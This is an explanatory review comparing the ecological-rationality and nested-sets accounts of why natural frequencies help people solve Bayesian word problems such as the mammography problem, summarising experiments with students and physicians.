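# Ecological Rationality and Nested Sets: Two Accounts of How People Reason about Probabilities

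## What is a Bayesian word problem, and how do natural frequencies change it?

A Bayesian word problem gives the reader three numbers and one piece of evidence and asks how probable a hypothesis is. For example, the reader may have to work out how likely it is that a patient has a disease given a positive test, or that a blue taxi caused an accident given an eyewitness's report. The right answer follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability. Psychologists have given such problems to students and doctors since the 1970s, and most people get them wrong. In the mid-1990s, several psychologists found that many more people succeed when the problem presents the same information as counts of cases, such as 10 out of every 1,000 women, instead of percentages.

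Almost all researchers now accept that counts help people solve Bayesian word problems, but they disagree about why. According to the ecological rationality account, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed with colleagues, counts help because the mind is adapted to take in statistical information in that form. According to the nested-sets account, they help because they make clear which groups lie inside which.

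### The mammography problem in percentages

The best-known example is the mammography problem. The physician David Eddy published it in 1982, and the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reworded it in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) for the experiment that started the present debate. A forty-year-old woman goes to a routine screening. The probability that a woman like her has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is 80%. If she does not, it is 9.6%. Her mammogram is positive. How probable is it that she has breast cancer?

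The 1% is the base rate, which is how common the condition is before anyone looks at the evidence. The 80% is the hit rate, or sensitivity to doctors, which is how often the evidence appears when the condition is present. The 9.6% is the false-alarm rate, which is how often the evidence appears when the condition is absent. Psychologists call this way of stating the problem the probability format. Each percentage is a share of a different group, so the 80% is a share of the women with cancer and the 9.6% is a share of the women without it. The answer has to be a share of yet another group, the women with a positive mammogram. This group is the answer's reference class, and none of the three percentages gives its size.

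Bayes' theorem supplies the missing step. Write p(cancer | positive) for the probability of cancer among women who test positive, with the upright bar meaning "given". Then:

p(cancer | positive) = p(cancer) × p(positive | cancer) / [p(cancer) × p(positive | cancer) + p(no cancer) × p(positive | no cancer)]

The top of the fraction is the probability that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. The bottom is the probability that she tests positive at all, with or without cancer. With the numbers from the problem:

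(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095) = 0.078

So the probability of cancer is 7.8%. It is this low because 99 women in 100 do not have the disease. Only a small percentage of them test positive, but they still account for many more positive tests than the few women with cancer, most of whom test positive. Most people expect a far higher probability because the test seems fairly good.

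Anyone who works the answer out this way has to subtract the base rate from 100%, multiply the base rate by the hit rate, multiply the remaining 99% by the false-alarm rate, add the two products, and divide. All five operations are on percentages or decimals. The arithmetic is not difficult for an adult with a pencil, but a person who has never met the theorem has to figure out from the text which operations to perform.

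### The same problem in counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's other version of the problem gives counts of women. Out of every 1,000 forty-year-old women in routine screening, 10 have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 will get a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without breast cancer, 95 will also get one. Participants must then say how many of the women with a positive mammogram have breast cancer.

In total, 8 + 95 = 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, so the answer is 8 out of 103, again 7.8%. The solver adds once and divides once, working with whole numbers throughout. If the text states the 103, the solver only has to divide. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, use the number of such steps as a general measure of how hard a Bayesian problem is.

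Numbers of this kind are natural frequencies, whole-number counts that come from dividing one sample into groups and subgroups. They let the solver ignore the base rate. The calculation 8 / (8 + 95) doesn't include the 10 women in 1,000 who have the disease, but both counts already depend on that rate. The 8 is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80, and the 95 is 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.096, rounded. Whoever wrote the problem has already done these multiplications. If the disease were ten times as common, 100 women in 1,000 would have it, 80 of them would test positive, and so would about 86 of the other 900. The answer would rise to 80 out of 166, or 48%, and a solver could still get it from the 80 and the 86 alone.

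Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore call base-rate neglect "perfectly rational" for someone with counts of this sort. But Ayal and Beyth-Marom point out that people who reach the answer this way do not necessarily understand any better why base rates matter.

### Natural sampling, and frequencies that lose the base rate

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage illustrate how such counts could arise in ordinary life with a story about an old physician in a society without writing, who has only her own cases to learn from. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a severe disease. Of those 10, 8 showed a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. To estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, she has to recall only the 8 and the 95. She gathered these counts by natural sampling, which means counting cases as they come, without fixing in advance how many sick and healthy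 people to observe.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also make an evolutionary argument. Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century, too recently for humans to have evolved an ability to deal with them. Counts of events have always been available to animals and people, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite evidence that foraging bumblebees, ducks and rats are highly sensitive to how often things happen. They infer that if the mind has any procedure for Bayesian inference, natural frequencies are its proper input. They compare the probability format to binary numbers entered into a pocket calculator built for decimal numbers, where wrong answers don't prove that the calculator can't multiply. The comparison shows that such a mismatch is possible, but it isn't evidence that the mind has the procedure.

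Many counts do not come from natural sampling. A researcher evaluating a cancer test will often recruit equal numbers of women with and without the disease, say 1,000 of each. About 800 of the women with cancer will test positive, and about 96 of those without it. These are whole-number frequencies, but they do not show how common cancer is, because the researcher chose the group sizes. Rescaling natural frequencies to a fixed group size, such as turning 8 of 10 into 800 of 1,000, removes the same information. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, call the result normalised frequencies.

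| | Probability format | Natural frequencies | Normalised frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 8 of 10 | 800 of 1,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 9.6% | 95 of 990 | 96 of 1,000 |
| Simple ratio of positives | not available | 8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8% | 800 / (800 + 96) = 89% |
| Base rate needed? | yes | no | yes |

A reader who treats normalised frequencies as natural ones gets 89%, more than ten times the correct answer. To correct the error, the reader has to multiply the base rate back in, either by reducing the 800 to 8 and the 96 to 95 or by treating the numbers as probabilities and using the full form of Bayes' theorem.

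In 1999 Lewis and Keren, two critics of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, compared natural frequencies with normalised ones. Ayal and Beyth-Marom report that 30% of the participants given natural frequencies answered correctly, compared with 4% of those given normalised frequencies. Lewis and Keren took this as evidence against the idea that frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that they had never claimed that every kind of frequency helps. They had earlier used the label "frequency format", but readers kept misunderstanding it, so they changed it to "natural frequencies".

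In their second study from 1995, each of 15 students at the University of Konstanz worked through 72 tasks. Half of the tasks gave percentages as one person's chances ("the probability is 1%"), and the other half gave them as shares of a group ("1% of women"). Group percentages are frequencies in a sense, since they concern how many women have the disease, but they did not help. The students reached the Bayesian answer by Bayesian reasoning in 60 of 540 attempts with group percentages and in 66 of 540 with single-person probabilities. Each group percentage is still taken out of its own 100%, so the solver must do the same five operations.

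### The early failures and base-rate neglect

Before the 1990s nearly all experimenters used percentages, and people did very poorly. Eddy gave his version of the problem to what he called an informal group of about 100 physicians (recounted in Galloway, 2011, *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*). His figures differed slightly from the later ones, with a hit rate of 79.2% and a correct answer of 7.7%. About 95 of the 100 physicians estimated the probability of cancer at around 75%, almost ten times too high. Later authors usually summarise this as 5% correct, or "fewer than 5%". That figure is an upper bound, since the remaining physicians may also have been wrong, and an informal poll is a weak basis for an exact percentage.

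Casscells and colleagues had already published a shorter question in 1978, which they put to doctors, staff and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. Someone tests positive, and nothing is known about their symptoms. What is the chance that they have the disease? If the test catches every real case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is roughly 1 in 51, or 2%. According to Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, 18% of respondents answered 2%, while 45% answered 95%. The results were little better in 2014, when Manrai and colleagues put the question to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students and 14 of them got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

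The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had by then shaped how researchers interpreted such answers, writing in 1972 that in weighing evidence a person "is not Bayesian at all". They and their followers explained the errors as base-rate neglect, which means judging from the evidence about the case while giving too little weight to how common the condition is. The usual sign of this neglect is answering with the hit rate. Barbey and Sloman's *Base-rate respect* (2007), which defends the nested-sets account, describes the hit rate as the most common answer in both Eddy's and Casscells's studies. That fits Eddy's physicians well enough but is a little loose for Casscells's question, which gives no hit rate. The 95% answer there can only come from subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 100%, though it too leaves out the base rate.

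"Base-rate neglect" may not be the right name for most of the errors, even though the term is well known. Johnson and Tubau note that the typical mistake changes with the wording of the problem, and that some people answer with the base rate alone. It is also hard to infer people's reasoning from their answers. In the mammography problem, a person who repeats the hit rate answers 80%, and a person who subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate answers 70.4%. Most of Eddy's physicians gave answers between those values, and we can't tell from the answers alone which of the two they did.

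### Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment

For this reason Gigerenzer and Hoffrage collected their participants' working as well as their answers. They recruited 60 students at the University of Salzburg, mostly in psychology, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. The 15 problems included the mammography problem, a problem about an HIV test, and the cab problem, in which an eyewitness says that the taxi in an accident was blue.

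The experimenters wrote each problem in four versions, combining two formats, probabilities and natural frequencies, with two "menus", their term for how the text divides up the information. The standard menu has the familiar three numbers. The short menu has only the two needed for the final division. In the mammography problem, 103 of every 1,000 women get a positive result, and 8 of every 1,000 have both cancer and a positive result (10.3% and 0.8% in the probability format). Every student saw each problem in two of the four versions, one week apart, and so worked on 30 tasks.

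The scoring was strict. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it matched the correct value to the nearest full percentage point above or below and if the student's notes, drawings or calculations showed a Bayesian method. A lucky guess therefore did not count. A student who set up the right fraction and then slipped in the division did get credit, since the experimenters were not testing arithmetic. They also accepted certain shortcuts where these came close enough, such as dividing the 8 by the 95 instead of by the 103 when false alarms greatly outnumber hits. The shares of Bayesian answers were:

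| | Probability format | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard menu (three numbers) | 16% | 46% |
| Short menu (two numbers) | 28% | 50% |

Later papers report these results differently. Barbey and Sloman compare 16% with 46%, which is the cleanest choice because both versions contain the same three pieces of information. Ayal and Beyth-Marom combine the menus and give about 20% and about 50%. Johnson and Tubau compare 16% with "near 50%". All these figures come from the same four conditions, but comparing 16% with 50% changes both the format and the menu, so it slightly overstates the benefit of frequencies.

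The menu mattered much less than the format. The short menu added 12 percentage points with probabilities and about 4 with natural frequencies. This is as expected from the count of operations, since the short menu saves the solver several steps in the probability format but only one addition in the frequency format. Having fewer numbers to handle also can't be the only reason people do better with frequencies, because the three-number frequency version did better than the two-number probability version, 46% to 28%.

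The students' written working shows where many of the non-Bayesian answers went wrong. In the standard probability format, 69 of the 433 answers were Bayesian. In 99 others the student gave the hit rate, sometimes adjusting it by a few percentage points, and in 30 the student subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. So 129 answers, or 30%, made little or no use of the base rate. In another 39, the student multiplied the base rate by the hit rate but left out the false alarms, which gives 0.8% in the mammography problem. This was the most common mistake when the experimenters pooled the four versions, mainly because the short menu states the 0.8% directly and students could copy it. The experimenters could not identify the method behind 119 answers.

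The advantage of natural frequencies was not equally large for every problem. In their 1999 reply, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reanalyzed the 15 problems and found that natural frequencies did hardly any better than probabilities on the cab problem. Mellers and McGraw, two other critics, had found the same in their own experiment and suspected that the benefit shrinks when the events in question are common (the base rate in the cab problem is 15%). The reanalysis did not support this explanation, because three other problems with even higher base rates showed the usual benefit. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage conceded that they did not know why the cab problem was different.

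Success rates also varied a lot between groups of participants. Mellers and McGraw's students did less than half as well overall as the Salzburg students. Practice does not seem to explain the gap, since the Salzburg students did slightly better on their first problem than on the remaining 29. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage guessed that differences in school mathematics were the cause. The average success rate across many later experiments is lower still, at about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies in a 2017 meta-analysis that *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites.

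### Physicians

Students might struggle with test results because they never have to interpret any. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore studied 48 physicians in Munich, who had 14 years of professional experience on average (Gigerenzer, 1996, *The Psychology of Good Judgment*). Each physician worked on four diagnostic problems, two in each format. The problems involved diagnosing breast cancer from a mammogram, colon cancer from a test for blood in the stool, and two rarer conditions. The mammography problem now had a false-alarm rate of 10%, or 99 of the 990 women without breast cancer, so the correct answer was 8 out of 107, about 7.5%.

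The physicians reasoned in a Bayesian way in 10% of cases with probabilities and in 46% with natural frequencies. The students, working with the standard menu, did better than the physicians with probabilities and equally well with natural frequencies, so years of practice had brought no visible advantage. The physicians also took about a quarter longer over the probability versions. One of them, the 59-year-old director of a university clinic, added the hit rate to the false-alarm rate and concluded that a woman with a positive mammogram had a 90% chance of cancer. "Oh, what nonsense", he said of his attempt. He then solved both of his frequency problems and remarked that they were easy, although he told the interviewer that he did not know Bayes' theorem. A 49-year-old private practitioner failed all four problems, including the two with natural frequencies. His 18-year-old daughter, who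 was nearby, solved all four by drawing a tree that split the patients into groups.

Patients also hear mistakes like the clinic director's. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe an AIDS counsellor, one of 20 they studied in real sessions, who told a low-risk client that about 0.1% of men like him carried HIV and that the test was right 99.9% of the time for infected and uninfected people alike. When the client asked what a positive result would mean, the counsellor said the chance of infection would be 99.9%. Natural frequencies make the error easy to see. Of 1,000 such men, one is infected and tests positive, and about one of the 999 others also tests positive, so a man who tests positive has about a 1 in 2 chance of being infected.

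### What the two accounts dispute

In 1999 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote that the benefit itself was "no longer in dispute". According to Johnson and Tubau's 2015 review, both camps also agree that frequencies without the natural structure, like the 800 of 1,000 above, do little better than percentages.

The two versions of the mammography problem differ in several ways at once, so it remains unclear which difference helps people solve it. The frequency version uses whole numbers, needs fewer operations, describes many women instead of one, and asks for an answer in the form "so many out of so many". It also makes the groups easy to see, with the 8 inside the 10 and the 10 inside the 1,000. On the ecological rationality account, the counts help because natural sampling produces them and the mind is therefore prepared for them. Defenders of nested sets reply that making the groups visible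 would be enough, and that people would reason just as well about them in another notation.

The 1995 experiment included an early test of this. The short probability menu directly gives the share of women with both cancer and a positive test, so it shows part of the group structure without any counts. It raised success from 16% to 28%, while the matching frequency version reached 50%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage took the gap as a sign that structure alone cannot account for the effect. But it is hard to see one group inside another from 0.8% and 10.3%, so the short menu may not have made the sets clear. A better test needs a problem without frequencies whose sets are as easy to see as the 8 women among the 103.

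## Can people solve the problems without frequencies if the sets are clear?

In *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) wrote problems whose numbers are arranged like natural frequencies but describe one person's chances instead of a count of people. In one, a person who takes a medical test has 4 chances out of 100 of having an infection. Of those 4 chances, 3 go with a positive reaction to the test, as do 12 of the 96 chances of not having the infection. Pierre has a positive reaction. How likely is it that he has the infection?

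Out of Pierre's 100 chances, 3 + 12 = 15 go with a positive reaction, and 3 of those 15 go with the infection. The answer is therefore 3 out of 15, or 20%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The base rate is 4%, the hit rate is 3 out of 4 (75%) and the false-alarm rate is 12 out of 96 (12.5%), so:

(0.04 × 0.75) / (0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.125) = 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.20

Psychologists call this way of writing the numbers the chances format. Like natural frequencies, it leaves the solver with one addition and one division. But it describes no counted cases, because Pierre is either infected or not, and nobody could count his chances the way the old physician counted her patients. If people reason well only about cases they could have counted, the chances format shouldn't help them much. On the nested-sets account, it should help about as much as natural frequencies do, because the 3 lies inside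 the 4, and the 4 inside the 100, in the same way.

Girotto and Gonzalez, however, expected people without training in probability to need more than clear sets. They predicted that these people would succeed if they could get the answer directly from the relations between the sets and the question also made it easy to think of the right sets.

### The form of the question

To test the second part of this prediction, Girotto and Gonzalez gave the chances problem to 80 undergraduates at the University of Provence, as Barbey and Sloman recount. Half got a question close to the usual one and had to fill in how many chances, out of how many, there were that the infection went with Pierre's positive reaction. The other half got a two-step question, which asked how many chances out of 100 Pierre had of a positive reaction, and how many of those would go with the infection. The correct entries are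 15 and 3.

Of the 40 students given the usual question, 3 (8%) solved the problem, compared with 17 (43%) of the 40 given the two-step question. Girotto and Gonzalez found the same pattern when they stated the problem in natural frequencies, with 18% correct for the usual kind of question and 58% for the two-step kind.

Changing the question added 35 to 40 percentage points, while changing chances to frequencies added 10 to 15. The second difference was not statistically reliable, and Girotto and Gonzalez concluded that people can reason about probabilities and frequencies alike if they can picture the subsets. That conclusion is a little too strong for an experiment of this size. If the frequency groups also had about 40 students each, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points. Both comparisons favoured frequencies, so the results are compatible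 with either a modest advantage for frequencies or none.

The question may also explain part of the rise from 16% to 46% in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 experiment, because one version asked about a group of women and the other about a single woman. It is hard to say how large that part is, since the 1995 frequency question asked for both numbers of the answer at once and did not guide solvers through them as Girotto and Gonzalez's did.

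The two-step question arguably gives too much away. To find out how likely it is that Pierre is infected, a solver has to realise that the positive reactions form the reference class and that their total is missing from the text. The two-step question asks for this total outright. It also never asks for a probability, so a student could write 15 and 3 without seeing that together they mean a 20% chance. This limits what the 43% shows about understanding. But natural frequencies also leave the solver less to work out, so neither kind of help shows much about what people could do without it.

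Barbey and Sloman think that the effect of the question counts against the strongest versions of the ecological account, on which the mind has a specialised device for natural frequencies. If such a device turned the counts into an answer automatically, it would be odd for 82% of students to fail with natural frequencies because of how the question was put. Johnson and Tubau similarly conclude that people solve even the simplest of these problems by deliberately working through the words and numbers, not automatically. A milder version of the ecological account, on which people apply a simple rule of thumb to natural frequencies (divide the hits by all the positives), has less trouble here, because people would still have to recognise that the question calls for the rule.

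### Which groups the numbers have to show

Girotto and Gonzalez also varied which numbers the problem gave while keeping the helpful question. In one study, 4 of 100 people had the infection and 3 of those 4 reacted to the test, as before. For the 96 uninfected people, though, the text gave the number who did not react, 84, so the solver had to subtract (96 − 84 = 12) before adding and dividing. Girotto and Gonzalez called this a defective partition, meaning that the text divides the people into groups correctly but gives the size of a group the answer doesn't need instead of one it does. In this version, 35% of participants solved the problem, compared with 53% in the standard one.

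All the numbers in the defective partition are counts from a single sample, and every group is clearly part of a larger one. Yet having to do one subtraction lowered performance by 18 points. To make the sets clear, then, the text has to show the particular subgroups that the answer uses, which psychologists call a partitive structure, and not just some groups inside others. The ecological account can also explain this result, because an extra operation makes the problem harder on either view.

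In another study, the frequencies came from several separate samples instead of one sample divided into groups. Nobody solved this version or the ordinary probability version, even though the question for the frequency version again asked for the two parts of the answer. Like the normalised frequencies in Lewis and Keren's experiment, these counts do not contain the base rate, so both accounts again predict failure. But the study does rule out the idea that whole numbers, or talk of many people, are enough to make a problem easy.

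### Partitive wording with percentages

The chances format still uses the whole numbers of natural frequencies. Macchi (2000), in *Partitive formulation of information in probabilistic problems*, moved further from them by using percentages. She argued that what matters is whether the text defines the group each number is part of. The usual mammography problem states that if a woman has breast cancer, the probability is 80% that she will test positive. A partitive version states that out of the women with breast cancer, 80% will test positive. The percentage is the same, but the second sentence names the group it is taken from.

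Macchi made the change because of how people understand the first sentence. Macchi and Bagassi (2007) later wrote in *The underinformative formulation of conditional probability* that the classic wording does not convey that the hit rate is independent of the base rate. The 80% stays the same whether the disease affects 1 woman in 100 or half of all women. Statisticians understand this from the words "if a woman has breast cancer" because they know the convention. Other people may think the 80% describes how well the test works in general and already accounts for the rarity of the disease, so they see no reason to use the base rate again.

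Macchi compared groups of about 30 people. Barbey and Sloman report that with non-partitive wording, 6% gave the Bayesian answer when the problem used probabilities and 3% when it used frequencies. With partitive wording, 40% did so with natural frequencies, and 33% and 36% did so with two versions in probabilities. So people did much better when the text named the groups, and using counts instead of probabilities made little difference.

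In her abstract, she describes this as an almost complete elimination of the bias, but 60% or more of people still did not get the right answer. She may mean that fewer people ignored the base rate, which is a weaker achievement because someone can use the base rate and still combine it wrongly with the other numbers.

Two features of Macchi's materials allow a different explanation. Dewitt, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Nested Sets and Natural Frequencies*, point out that her probability versions gave the base rate as a count, such as 10 out of 1,000 women, and only the other two numbers as percentages. A reader who starts with 10 women can easily convert 80% to 8 women. The partitive wording also refers to groups of women instead of the one woman in the standard wording, and this change alone may help.

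Even so, partitive percentages are harder for the ecological account to explain than the chances format is. To use them, people have to take 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it, which means multiplying by the base rate. Dewitt and colleagues note that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had suggested in 1995 that base-rate neglect may come naturally when people move from natural frequencies to other formats, because our ancestors never needed to multiply a base rate back in. Yet a third of Macchi's participants did the calculation correctly. Fenwick and colleagues are right, though, that the ecological account never ruled out correct answers in probability formats, only that it predicted they would take more work.

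Together, Macchi's results and Girotto and Gonzalez's suggest that people need both a partitive structure and a question that asks about the two parts of the answer. With the structure but the usual question, 8% succeeded with chances and 18% with frequencies. With the two-part question but no partitive structure, 3% succeeded in Macchi's study and nobody did in Girotto and Gonzalez's. With both, between 33% and 58% succeeded. The pattern is clear, but the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight because the comparisons are across different problems and different students.

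### Evans, Sloman and the size of the frequency effect

While some researchers tried to raise performance without frequencies, others found that frequencies raised it less than expected. The largest recorded effect came from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in 1996. They reworked the Harvard question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and the share of Bayesian answers rose from 12% to 72%.

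Evans, Handley and colleagues (2000) tested Cosmides and Tooby's conclusion in three experiments, reported in *Frequency versus probability formats in statistical word problems*. In the first, 24% of the 42 people given probabilities and 35% of the 43 given frequencies reached the Bayesian answer, a difference that was not reliable. Evans and colleagues concluded that frequencies do not help in general, but do help when the presentation makes it easy to build what they called a set inclusion mental model, a picture in the mind of one group lying inside another.

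They also found that frequencies could do harm. People who had to express their judgment as a frequency were more likely to ignore the test result and answer with the base rate. This is the opposite of base-rate neglect, and neither account predicts it in any obvious way, though it fits Johnson and Tubau's remark that the typical error changes with the wording.

In 2003 Sloman, who would later write the review with Barbey, published a set of experiments with three colleagues. The first one also started from Cosmides and Tooby's materials. With single-event probabilities, 20% of 25 participants succeeded, and with natural frequencies 51% of 45 did. The researchers then wrote a third version which kept the single-event probabilities but made the groups clear. It asked for the chance that a person who had tested positive actually had the disease, so the reader had to think of anyone with a positive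 result, where the standard question concerns a particular individual such as Pierre. Of 48 participants, 48% solved this version, practically the same share as with natural frequencies. (Sloman and colleagues had similar success with a diagram of the groups.)

When they ran the frequency version again with 48 new participants, only 31% succeeded, which was not reliably better than the 20% for probabilities. The two groups who saw natural frequencies differed by 20 points, more than any difference between frequencies and clear sets in these studies. Success clearly depends on who takes part. Barbey and Sloman cite work by Brase and colleagues from 2006, who found higher success in experiments that paid their participants and recruited them from highly selective universities.

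The table puts the results side by side. A dash means that the experiment had no such condition or that the comparison does not apply.

| Experiment | Probabilities, sets unclear | Chances or probabilities, sets clear | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girotto and Gonzalez, usual question | – | 8% | 18% |
| Girotto and Gonzalez, two-step question | – | 43% | 58% |
| Macchi | 6% | 33% and 36% | 40% |
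| Evans and colleagues, first experiment | 24% | – | 35% |
| Sloman and colleagues, first experiment | 20% | 48% | 51% |

Clear sets account for most of the improvement in Macchi's and Sloman's experiments. But performance is higher with frequencies than with clear sets alone in every row that allows the comparison, by 3 to 15 points. None of these gaps is reliable by itself. A small real advantage for frequencies would produce this pattern, but the strict nested-sets account predicts no such advantage, because it holds that any clear display of the groups works just as well.

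### Natural frequencies under another name?

Hoffrage, Gigerenzer, Krauss and Martignon replied to several of these papers in *Representation facilitates reasoning* (2002). They argued that their critics, among them Evans, Macchi, and Girotto and Gonzalez, had mistaken normalised frequencies for natural ones, a confusion that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had tried to clear up in 1999. They also argued that "nested sets" and the "subset principle", which the critics had used to explain what natural frequencies do, were "nothing more than vague labels" for properties that natural frequencies already have.

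They also objected to the chances format, arguing that Pierre's chances were natural frequencies disguised as probabilities and lacked the properties of true probabilities. If so, Girotto and Gonzalez had only shown again that natural frequencies help, not whether untrained people can handle probabilities.

It is easy to see why someone might say this. Suppose there are N equally likely chances for Pierre, n(positive) of them involve a positive reaction, and n(infected and positive) involve both the reaction and the infection. Then the probability that he is infected, given the positive reaction, is:

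[n(infected and positive) / N] / [n(positive) / N] = n(infected and positive) / n(positive)

The N cancels, leaving the simple ratio that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had derived for natural frequencies. The only difference is that n now counts possibilities for one man instead of people. Ordinary probabilities do not simplify this way, because each is relative to its own 100%.

Girotto and Gonzalez (2002), in *Chances and frequencies in probabilistic reasoning*, replied that numbers of chances do represent probabilities, and that untrained people don't confuse them with frequencies. They concluded that there was no evidence that natural frequencies have a special status in the mind, or that the mind cannot deal with probabilities.

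Girotto and Gonzalez have the stronger argument mathematically. Saying that Pierre has 4 chances out of 100 of being infected means that his probability of infection is 4%, and people calculated probabilities from equally likely chances long before they defined them as frequencies. The wording is unusual for a textbook, but it still expresses a probability. This doesn't settle how the participants understood it, though, since they might have read "chances" and thought of 100 people like Pierre.

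The exchange did settle that a good number of students can solve a problem even if it doesn't describe many people. The two camps also agree that the partitive structure makes the arithmetic easier. Defenders of natural frequencies later accepted that the chances wording was new, but considered it consistent with their own analysis because the numbers are the same. Fenwick and colleagues, who reviewed the debate in 2026, see substantial overlap between the accounts on sets and subsets.

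Whether chances are natural frequencies, though, is partly a matter of definition. If the term covers any whole numbers with a partitive structure, the chances format uses natural frequencies and can't be evidence against them. But nobody has ever sampled Pierre's chances, so this definition weakens the link to natural sampling, which was the reason to expect the mind to be prepared for such numbers. If the term covers only counts of observed or observable cases, the link holds, but the 43% and 48% results show that people can solve the problems without such counts. The ecological account needs the narrow definition for its evolutionary argument and the broad one for its reply to Girotto and Gonzalez.

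The nested-sets account has also been criticized as vague, because it has no separate measure of how clear the sets in a problem are. When students fail the chances problem with the usual question, its supporters can always say that the question hid the sets, and when students succeed, that it showed them. Girotto and Gonzalez did state in advance which versions would be easy, so their explanation was more than an excuse after the fact. But they based their predictions on the text of each problem, as did their opponents. To separate the accounts further, researchers had to find out how readers thought about the numbers.

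### What readers have in mind when the numbers are the same

The wording "10 chances out of 1,000" is ambiguous, because readers can take it either as a probability or as a frequency. In 2008 a psychologist on the ecological side ran a series of experiments in which participants solved problems with this wording and reported how they had understood it. Those who had read the chances as frequencies solved the problems more often than those who had read them as probabilities, across different versions of the problems and different populations. Participants also did better with clearly worded natural frequencies than with chances, whereas Girotto and Gonzalez had found only a small and unreliable gap between the two. In later experiments that combined chances with pictures, participants who read the chances as frequencies again tended to do better.

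This is what we would expect if the "disguise" argument were right, but it is only a correlation. People who are good with numbers may be more flexible in how they read "chances" and also better at the problems. Someone who thinks of 1,000 women probably also thinks of groups of women, and thinking of groups could be what helps. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to measure both ways of thinking in the same people.

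Researchers tested this in two experiments, published in 2015, with 169 social science students at a university in Slovakia. In the first, 84 students solved a problem about applicants for admission, worded in either natural frequencies or chances. The correct answer was 3 out of 22 in both versions. The students then rated their own thinking on two seven-point scales. One scale ran from treating the task as a conversion into percentages or probabilities to treating it as a task about sets and subsets. The other ran from seeing the information as frequencies to seeing it as probabilities.

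Students again did reliably better with natural frequencies than with chances, even though the two versions had the same numbers and the same partitive structure. The ratings point to a reason. Students who saw natural frequencies were more inclined to describe the task as one about sets, but no more inclined to describe the information as frequencies. The set ratings, but not the frequency ratings, statistically accounted for the gap in success. All the students then solved a second problem, about German measles, in natural frequencies. Those who had started with natural frequencies tended to do better, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the set ratings again accounted for it better than the frequency ratings.

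The second experiment went beyond correlation by trying to change how people thought. The other 85 students first did 15 small exercises, either about sets or about converting numbers to a common scale such as percentages, and then solved the admission problem in chances. Those who had done the set exercises gave more Bayesian answers than those who had done the conversions. The set exercises also led students to rate the problem more as one about sets, while their frequency ratings did not reliably change. The researchers took all this as support for the nested-sets account alone.

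The evidence is good, but less one-sided than that. The set exercises reliably raised success only in comparison with the conversion exercises. The improvement over students from the first experiment who got the same chances problem without a warm-up was suggestive but not reliable. The shift in the ratings was also small, with an effect size of 0.19 for sets and 0.12 for frequencies. Only the shift for sets passed a one-sided test, but the two effect sizes are close enough that a larger sample might have shown an effect for both. The experiments are strong evidence that people can reason better about chances after thinking about sets, but they don't rule out that thinking about frequencies would help too.

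### Thinking on paper

Dewitt and colleagues instead asked people to write down their thoughts as they solved a problem, and recorded their numerical answers only afterward. The 521 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. All the problems were about mammograms and gave percentages throughout, including the base rate, which removes the doubt about Macchi's mixed format. Half of the versions described an individual's chances in the standard way, and the other half used Macchi's partitive wording, with percentages "out of those women who have breast cancer" and out of those who do not.

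In one of the partitive versions, 10% of women have breast cancer, 76% of those women test positive, and 15% of the others do too. The Bayesian answer is 7.6 / (7.6 + 13.5), or 36%. Other versions used rounder numbers or a test that never missed a cancer, but neither change made a reliable difference.

With the standard wording, 9.0% of answers were correct, compared with 18.1% with the partitive wording. So Macchi's effect is real, and it does not depend on giving the base rate as a count. The effect was much smaller than in her study, where about a third of participants had succeeded. Dewitt and colleagues did not include a natural-frequency version. They compared their 18% with the 24% average for natural frequencies in the 2017 meta-analysis and thought it plausible that frequencies have some advantage, because they save the solver a step. For explaining risks to the public, they recommend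 natural frequencies where possible and partitive percentages otherwise.

Two of the researchers then read what people had written, without knowing which version each person had seen, and a third settled their disagreements. They looked for set representations and conversions to counts. For a set representation, the person had to describe in words the healthy women who test positive as part of all the healthy women and, where the test could miss cancers, the sick women who test positive as part of all the sick women. For a conversion to counts, the person had to turn the base rate into a number of people before starting, for instance by writing that 10 of 100 women have cancer.

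87 people showed a set representation, and 87 converted to counts, with 50 people doing both. Adding the two wordings together gives these success rates:

| What the person wrote | Number who succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 of 397 | 2% |
| Counts of people only | 2 of 37 | 5% |
| Set representation only | 20 of 37 | 54% |
| Both | 40 of 50 | 80% |

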